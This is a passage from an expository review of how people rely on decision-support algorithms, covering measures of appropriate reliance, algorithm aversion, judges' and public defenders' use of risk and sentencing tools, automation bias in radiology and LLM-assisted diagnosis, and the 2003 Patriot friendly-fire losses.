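The operator who switches on 28 cases and resists on 12 sides with the algorithm in 36 disagreements, including 8 where it is wrong. The ideal number is 40. Someone who sided with it 36 times and chose those cases perfectly would get 186 correct, against the benchmark of 190. The reliance loss is therefore 4/20, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is 16/20, or 0.8. This operator relies on the algorithm nearly the right amount, and most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. For the operator who always follows the algorithm, the whole loss is reliance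 loss, because always following leaves no choice about which cases to follow.

Following less advice would help the second operator only if they could pick out some of the cases where the algorithm is wrong. If they rejected a random third of the advice they disagreed with, their expected score would drop from 170 to about 163. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

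The scores can reflect how serious each error is, rather than just the number of correct decisions. A hospital could give a missed infection ten times the weight of an unnecessary test, which would change the appropriate level of reliance. This is an advantage over relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count every error of a given kind equally.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that adding explanations had brought no further benefit because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem.

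In the second experiment, participants had to detect fake hotel reviews. The algorithm was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement. Under this design, people had almost no chance to improve on the algorithm, however well they used it.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first decision, as Schemmer and colleagues' measures require, can therefore change how people rely on the algorithm. An experiment that does this may make reliance look better than it would be in a control room where operators aren't asked to decide first.

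The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues fit it exactly to the experimental data, which overstates how well a real person could have done. They report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Their framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the algorithm's, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who settles on a dose between the two.

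### What researchers measure in practice

Researchers have not agreed on any of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, comparing only the advice and the final decision with the correct answer. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took the dominance view, introduced by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, and measured whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

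These views give different counts for the same behaviour. In the 200-case example, the operator with mixed reliance switches to wrong advice in 8 cases and makes the same error as the algorithm in another 10. The traditional view counts all 18 as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues count only the 8 switches.

The terms also conflict. Dropping a wrong answer for correct advice is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. The dominance view also uses odds ratios instead of proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out. Readers therefore can't compare two rates of over-reliance without checking how each paper defines the term.

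Accuracy of the final decision was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Most of the studies looked at isolated decisions, although operators' reliance changes as they gain experience with a tool.

A more serious problem for operational work is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, many of them online crowd workers. Seven studies simulated the AI. Novices make many mistakes, so researchers get plenty of cases in which correct advice could help, but experts may provide very few. A controller who is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and if the algorithm is right on half of those, relative AI reliance is calculated from only ten cases. Measuring it well in a control room could take months of records.

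### Missed and misleading advice in a quiz tournament

In a recent experiment that did use skilled people, *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On each of 1,440 question parts, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with their stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, those of a randomly picked AI teammate 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

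When quiz teams were wrong and an AI had the right answer, they missed the correct advice 3.9% of the time. They switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Both rates are far lower than in the hotel-review experiment, where people failed to switch to correct advice more than 60% of the time. This may be because quiz players can more easily recognise a right answer once they see it, whereas a fake review can look genuine even after an algorithm has flagged it.

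The low rates also depend on which cases the researchers counted. In 820 of the 998 cases where a team could have missed correct advice, the team was unsure of its own answer, and it missed the advice in only 1.1% of those cases. When teams were confident and wrong, they missed it 16.9% of the time. The 1.7% rate covers 666 correct first answers, but at least one AI had supported 604 of them. In the other 62 cases, where neither AI supported the team's correct answer, AI advice misled the team 12.9% of the time. The 12.9% rate is the better guide to how teams handle misleading advice, though it comes from only about eight errors. The two totals, 998 and 666, add up to more than the number of question parts, so the exact rates need some caution.

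Teams did worst when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these 31 cases, which account for about half of the correct advice they missed. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs. But siding with a two-to-one majority is often sensible. By Guo and colleagues' standard, keeping the wrong answer was a mistake only if the explanations or other available information gave the team good reason to prefer the minority answer.

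### Decisions without a known right answer

Much operational work has no known correct answer to check a decision against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, but that doesn't settle whether following its advice was a good decision.

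Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration depends on three assumptions. The first is that the right answer is known, because otherwise nobody can say how trustworthy the tool is. The second is that the standard for judging the tool stays the same, although using the tool may change what people want. The third is that the goals and options are fixed in advance. A hiker, for example, could wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, but a study that records only whether people accept a recommendation leaves out those choices.

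They draw on a distinction in decision theory between small worlds, where people can list all the possible states and consequences, and large worlds, where they can't. They accept that trust calibration is useful in small worlds, but they object that many experiments turn large-world problems into small ones so that researchers can score the answers.

One reply is that trust calibration only needs a better formalisation, such as Guo and colleagues' framework. It doesn't require every good decision to turn out well, and it can weight outcomes differently, so a hiker who cares about shelter as well as distance could include both in the score. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once someone has settled the options, the possible outcomes and their value, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

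For some operational decisions, researchers can test an algorithm's advice against a clear standard. Air traffic control has explicit rules for how far apart aircraft must stay, so researchers can simulate a proposed turn and check whether it follows them. Court decisions are harder to check. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have been arrested again after release. Better mathematics can help estimate that missing outcome, but even with a correct prediction, the judge must decide how much the risk should count against the defendant's liberty.

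In air traffic control, several turns may be equally safe. If a controller rejects an algorithm's good proposal and issues another good turn, a yes-or-no measure would wrongly count this as under-reliance. Researchers can avoid this by giving the proposed turn and the controller's turn separate scores that cover safety, delay and the extra work each one creates.

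## Why people reject algorithms that outperform them

Operators who reject an algorithm's advice often rely on worse judgement of their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies that compared human and algorithmic predictions about health and behaviour. The algorithms did 10% better on average, and people seldom beat them. Yet when Scott Vrieze and William Grove surveyed 183 clinical psychologists in 2009, only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

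The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-author Jared Gaffe trace algorithm aversion to several causes, including a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, and a belief that some human experts have knowledge that algorithms lack. Not all of these are mistakes. An operator who has extra knowledge should sometimes reject an algorithm's advice, and one who objects to its use on moral grounds may be right even if its predictions are excellent.

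### After seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with about 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers and used details from real students' applications to predict how well each student had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model using the same details predicted more accurately than the participants.

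One group of participants saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, a second saw the results of 15 of their own, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Most people who had seen no results chose the model, but those who had seen it perform were much less likely to, even if they had seen it beat their own predictions. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

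Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who chooses a slow detour keeps trusting their own judgment, but may stop following a navigation system that chooses the same one. This extends the earlier finding that single failures weigh heavily on trust by comparing algorithms with people.

The participants had some reason to give up the model. In the same research programme, people credited algorithms with weighing information consistently, and humans with learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. If they are right, a person may correct an error next time, while a fixed formula will repeat it. But a person who starts out less accurate than the formula has to learn enough to overtake it, and the participants had no evidence that they could.

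### When people prefer the algorithm

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts professionally gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

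The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen mistakes also chose the algorithm. Logg's participants could also move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to let the algorithm make all ten predictions or none.

Whether people reject an algorithm also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and seven co-authors in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. The meta-analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each study's task on both conditions, and the pattern across studies fitted the proposal.

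This framework helps explain why accuracy may persuade an air traffic controller but not a judge. Keeping two converging aircraft apart does not need a personal approach, so a controller's resistance would have to come mainly from doubts about what the algorithm can do. A sentencing hearing is supposed to consider the individual, so people may object to an algorithm there even if they accept that it predicts well. However, the evidence is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways. Perceived capability can also change while the task stays the same, as when Dietvorst's participants lowered their opinion of the model within minutes of seeing it work.

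A second meta-analysis suggests that the average aversion is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. They argue that resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their data come from consumers, who, unlike operators, are rarely accountable for the result.

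People may also disagree with researchers about what counts as good performance. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, a research summary from the marketing institute MSI, notes that lay people may expect near-perfect predictions, which algorithms can deliver only where the outcome is highly predictable. Suppose an algorithm is always 10 points off, while a person is exactly right one time in five and 20 points off otherwise. The person's average error is larger, at 16 points, but only the person is ever exactly right. Choosing the person makes sense if only an exact answer is useful. It makes much less sense in work such as keeping aircraft apart, where large errors do most of the harm.

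### A little control over the output

If people dislike being stuck with an algorithm's mistakes, letting them correct some of its output might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then chose between the model and their own judgement for 20 predictions, under different rules.

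In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 32% of participants chose to use a model when they could not change its predictions. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 predictions. Both of these groups made more accurate predictions than the group that could not change anything. Participants with the 10-percentile limit adjusted the predictions by only 4.7 percentiles on average.

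People's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts less accurate, but limiting the size of the adjustments also limits the added error. If people move the predictions by 4.7 percentiles on average, the average error can't rise by more than 4.7 percentiles. Getting people to use the model at all can easily reduce the error by more than that.

In a further experiment, how much people could adjust the predictions made little difference to their choices, which suggests that they wanted some control rather than as much as possible. In another, people who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again. That belief was correct here, but control might produce the same confidence in a poor algorithm, so designers shouldn't take that confidence as a sign of calibrated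 trust.

The finding is harder to apply to decision support tools, because their operators already make the final decision. These operators resemble a fourth group in the experiment, whose members saw every prediction and could use it as they liked. If operators ignore such a tool, giving them control is unlikely to help. Limiting how far they can change its output could help, but the limit would have to suit the task. Moving a forecast by a few percentiles does little harm, but taking ten degrees off a turn could leave two aircraft too close together.

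### Sentence predictions for public defenders

Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Much of their work is advising clients on plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a better outcome, such as a shorter sentence. To judge an offer, the defender needs to estimate the sentence the client would otherwise get.

In 2016, the economist David Abrams emailed the head of a public defender's office to propose a software tool he had built with Megan Stevenson. It estimated the range of likely outcomes from facts such as the offence and the client's criminal record. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on a criminal defence lawyer's blog, reproduces the email. Abrams thought the tool would be especially useful to inexperienced defenders and could show a sceptical client that an offer was good. He wanted to choose at random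 which lawyers would receive it first.

This was apparently an early stage of the field experiment later reported in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026). Defenders expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, and tests showed that it predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not evaluate its effect on sentencing.

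Low use ruins such an experiment because researchers have to compare everyone who received the tool with everyone who did not. If they looked only at those who chose to use it, they could mistake a difference between lawyers for an effect of the tool. Suppose the tool shortened sentences by 10% when it was used, but lawyers used it in only one case in twenty. Average sentences in the group with the tool would fall by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation between cases would hide.

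Abrams and colleagues identified three barriers from interviews, a prediction quiz and the experiment. Lawyers set a high bar for new technology because they had established ways of working and doubted the benefits. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked some of the information they had, even though its predictions were still more accurate than their intuition. The algorithm's design also raised difficult ethical questions, which could reduce both trust and use.

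The experiment is a clear example of acceptance without adoption, and distrust only partly explains it. An accurate prediction of a sentence does not necessarily help in negotiating one. A defender might fully believe a prediction of 18 months and still have no use for it, because the prosecutor's offer is 12 months and the client wants to accept. Expressing early interest also took the defenders little effort, whereas opening the software took time in every case.

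The experiment doesn't fit the laboratory account of algorithm aversion very well either. The defenders used the software so little that they had few chances to lose confidence by watching it make mistakes. Like the dairy operators who ran the pump by hand, they also had few chances to see it do well.

Other tools may face different barriers. In *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report on interviews with 17 defenders about AI more generally. A common concern was hallucination, when a system that generates text makes false statements. This is a serious risk in a legal brief but has little to do with a sentence predictor's problems.

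### A risk tool that judges found useless

Judges in Pennsylvania have ignored a tool for reasons even less related to its accuracy. A 2010 state law required the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission to develop a tool that predicts reoffending, and courts began using it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about it. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The commission's initial analysis found no effect on sentencing.

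The instrument adds up points for characteristics such as age and previous convictions, giving a score from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21, for example, gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. But judges never see the score. A small box shows the words "Additional Information" if the score is low or high, so the least and most risky defendants get the same label. It means that the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. If the score is in the middle, the box shows "NA".

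An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's. After more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile, the commission removed the most controversial parts one by one. These changes addressed some objections but left judges with very little information.

Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool because of the changes made to it, differences between counties in how judges use background reports, and poor communication. A judge who orders a report in every case, for example, gains nothing from a suggestion to order one. Some judges did not know that they were supposed to use the tool, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Pruss argues that distrust does not explain why judges ignored the tool, since even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised it.

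Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, only 15 agreed to an interview. Those 15 were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so lack of awareness may be even more common among the rest. Interviews can't establish how much each factor contributed, but the content of the box alone makes the judges' behaviour reasonable. Their behaviour also probably doesn't count as algorithm aversion, because judges can't prefer their own prediction to a better one that the screen doesn't display.

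### When private information justifies an override

The defenders who said the algorithm lacked some of their information were probably right. Researchers call this private information, meaning facts the operator has and the algorithm does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

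Even with private information, operators improve accuracy by overriding an algorithm only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they override. This assumes there are two options and both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a tool predicts whether patients have an infection and is right for 85 out of 100. A fact about a patient then justifies an override only if it is more than about 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) as common among patients the tool gets wrong as among those it gets right.

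A doctor might know that a certain drug distorts one of the tool's measurements. If 8 of the 15 patients the tool gets wrong take the drug, and only 2 of the 85 it gets right, overriding the tool for all ten raises the number of correct predictions from 85 to 91. Suppose instead that the doctor has an uneasy feeling about 9 of the 15 wrong predictions and 30 of the 85 right ones. The feeling is informative, since it occurs for a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. But acting on it every time would correct 9 errors and create 30, leaving 64 correct predictions.

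The operator must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the tool already takes age into account, a doctor who raises its estimate because the patient is old gives age too much weight. This is a good reason to tell operators which facts an algorithm uses.

The threshold for treatment depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an infection is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of infection exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Fairly weak evidence that the tool lacks can then justify treating a patient despite the tool's low estimate of the chance of infection. Withholding treatment that the tool recommends requires much stronger evidence.

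### What judges' overrides achieve

Operators can rarely make these calculations, so it matters whether their overrides work in practice. The best evidence comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends release or detention. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

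A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, it estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extrapolated to what would happen if every defendant below a given score were released. The results depend on this extrapolation, though several alternative methods gave similar answers.

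The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. In the cases they overrode, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. About a fifth of the judges made overrides that contained some useful information, but not enough to match the algorithm.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used private information. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a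 serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk people.

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who improved on the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court couldn't identify these judges by seniority or by how often they overrode the algorithm, so it would need records of how their decisions turned out. Banning all overrides would raise average accuracy in this city, but would also discard the judgement of the few who improve on the algorithm.

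Evidence from other fields is also mostly unfavourable to overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse staff, and a study in which most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by the expected benefit to patients. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

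Overrides can also add bias or reduce it. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail about two-thirds of the time, according to a report quoted in *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020). Pruss cites research showing that Kentucky's judges did this more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities. But she describes a child neglect hotline where staff narrowed a racial gap by correcting an algorithm's errors.

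### When the goals differ

People may override an algorithm because they have a different goal, even when the override looks like a bad prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to help divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges responded to the scores. Defendants just below the cutoff for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

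Much of the disagreement concerned young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gave young people high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

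A judge can accept the prediction and still decide that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence. A researcher who counted only reoffending would call that decision under-reliance. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors. This objection applies less to the bail study, because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and the results were similar for defendants of different ages.

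Judges could excuse any override by appealing to another goal. One way to test such an appeal is to check whether they apply the goal consistently. Leniency towards young defendants follows a principle that judges can state openly. But Virginia's judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, and no legitimate aim of sentencing explains that difference.

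### Ethical objections to the tool

Some people object to an algorithm before asking whether it predicts well. The Appeal's *The Danger of Automating Criminal Justice* reports that all 25 speakers at a public hearing in Philadelphia opposed the tool that Pennsylvania's commission had proposed. Mark Houldin of the city's public defenders argued that it predicted police behaviour rather than the defendant's. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will rate them as more dangerous.

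The commission responded by predicting reconviction instead of rearrest. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but convictions still depend partly on whom the police arrest. Testing the model against more court records would not reveal the problem, because those records also reflect how the police work.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that using machine learning to predict individuals' futures as a basis for decisions raises moral concerns so serious that the practice fails by its own standards. Courts already make such predictions informally, so a defender of algorithms can reply that courts without them would still predict, but less accurately. That reply is strong when the law requires someone to estimate risk, as in bail, but weaker when a court could base its decision on what the person has done.

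Abrams's 2016 proposal for the public defenders' software outraged the lawyer behind Simple Justice, who argued that defenders must not test an unproven tool on people facing prison. He wrote that clients could not give informed consent because nobody yet knew whether the predictions were valid. Another lawyer replied in the comments that the tool would only supply information, which defenders could weigh against their own judgement.

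The objection is a good reason to test predictions on past cases before showing them to clients. It is a less convincing reason never to pilot the software, since a defender's unaided guess about a sentence may be untested too. Later evidence that the software predicted sentences better than the lawyers did resolves much of the worry about validity, but not whether defenders should use such predictions to persuade clients to accept a deal.

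More accurate predictions can make an ethical problem worse. If local courts punish Black defendants more harshly, for example, sentencing software could predict more accurately by including race. But a defense lawyer who relied on those predictions might then advise a Black client to accept a longer sentence than they would advise a white client to accept, because the offer looks good compared with what that court would be likely to impose. Leaving race out partly avoids this problem but may lead the lawyer to underestimate the sentence the client would face at trial.

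The experiment in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that people opposed algorithms because they saw a mismatch between their task and what the algorithm could do. The paper concludes that policymakers should not routinely dismiss such opposition as irrational, since it may point to consequences the designers missed. For a public defender's office, that means deciding what the predictions are for, and how lawyers may use them with clients, before asking the lawyers to trust them.

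## Why people accept wrong advice

Operators also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong advice that they might have rejected if they had checked the evidence themselves. Researchers use two overlapping terms for this, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes justify, as when a controller stops looking for conflicts because the software usually finds them. Automation bias is using an algorithm's output as a substitute for checking the evidence, as when a controller reads "R30" and relays the turn to the pilot without looking where it leads.

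### How a reliable tool weakens checking

Suppose a tool that suggests drug doses is wrong once in 200 cases, and a doctor needs a minute to check each dose. The doctor will need over three hours of checking, on average, to find one error. Almost every check confirms the suggestion, so checking soon feels like a waste of time.

The doctor then turns to other tasks, such as examining patients, and only glances at the tool's output. This is partly sensible, since a tool saves little time if its user redoes all its work. It becomes complacency when the harm from missed errors outweighs the time saved. If the one wrong dose could kill a patient, it is worth spending three hours to find it.

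The suggestion also changes what the doctor looks for. A doctor working alone would consider the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs before choosing a dose, but one who starts from a suggested dose may only ask whether it looks plausible. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. Such rules work well in the cases they fit, but can lead people to accept wrong advice in others.

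People also defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A doctor can compare a dose with a table in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may require another scan. An operator who checks less notices fewer errors, so the tool seems more reliable than it is.

### Errors of omission and commission

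An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a controller passes on a turn that leads into a third aircraft. An error of omission is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did while their ship drifted off course. Omissions are harder to catch because the screen shows no recommendation to question.

A similar distinction applies to alarms. Operators can respond to an alarm, and they can also take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The same alarm may deserve very different levels of trust in the two cases.

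Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a serious infection, and an alarm goes off for 18 of them and for 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 16%, are correct, so a nurse should check before treating anyone. But only 2 of the 884 patients without an alarm are infected, so the absence of an alarm is good evidence that a patient doesn't have the infection. A questionnaire about the nurse's trust in "the alarm" would mix trust that an alarm means infection with trust that no alarm means no infection.

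Now suppose the designers make the alarm less sensitive, and it goes off for 12 infected patients and 20 others. 38% of its warnings are now correct, so the nurses will probably trust it more. But 8 of the 968 patients without an alarm are infected, nearly four times the earlier rate. Nurses who rely on the alarm's silence as much as before will miss more infections.

### Radiologists and wrong AI ratings

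*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

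| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right, but a large difference when they were wrong. With a tool that was wrong 1% of the time, the most and least experienced groups would differ by less than three percentage points in overall accuracy, so a hospital might conclude that junior staff with the tool were nearly as good as senior staff.

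The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each drop may be the loss of useful help. The high error rate also makes the results hard to apply to practice. Frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so they might rely even more on a tool that was rarely wrong. But they might check more carefully when a real patient could be harmed.

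In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

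In both experiments, experience seemed to protect people from wrong advice, but by different amounts. The aneurysm result comes from only 30 readings per group in each condition, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune. The mammography result is a better guide for a hospital deciding whether senior staff need safeguards. In that experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

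### Physicians and flawed language-model advice

Language models might make automation bias worse, because they can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. Recent trials do show that flawed advice from a language model affects physicians, including those trained to evaluate such advice.

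*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

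Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points, twice the average drop.

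The trial shows that training did not prevent automation bias, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether training reduced it. There was also no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone or just benefited less than those given sound advice. Other studies have found both results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions removed much of that gain. Specialists did not improve even with the ordinary suggestions.

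### The Patriot losses of 2003

Automation bias has also contributed to deaths in combat. Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April (The Register, 2004).

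The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the campaign, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007). Nine were enemy missiles and two were these aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly forces.

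A reliable system can still produce that rate. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot units shot one down only about once in every 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even very rare failures could cause such losses. A crew that asked how often the software mistook an aircraft for a missile would have found good reason to trust it, but it would have been more useful to ask how often a target labelled as a missile really was one.

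Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training did not cover this. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", training was mostly rote drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they had in a sense done what the Army trained them to do. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the operators' misuse of the automation followed from its abuse by designers and managers.

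Over-reliance was only one of the causes. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and that Patriot units had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Crews who doubted the software would have had little else to check it against. The Board recommended more operator control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Taking time to check each target may protect friendly aircraft, but the delay may let a missile through.

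### The school in Minab

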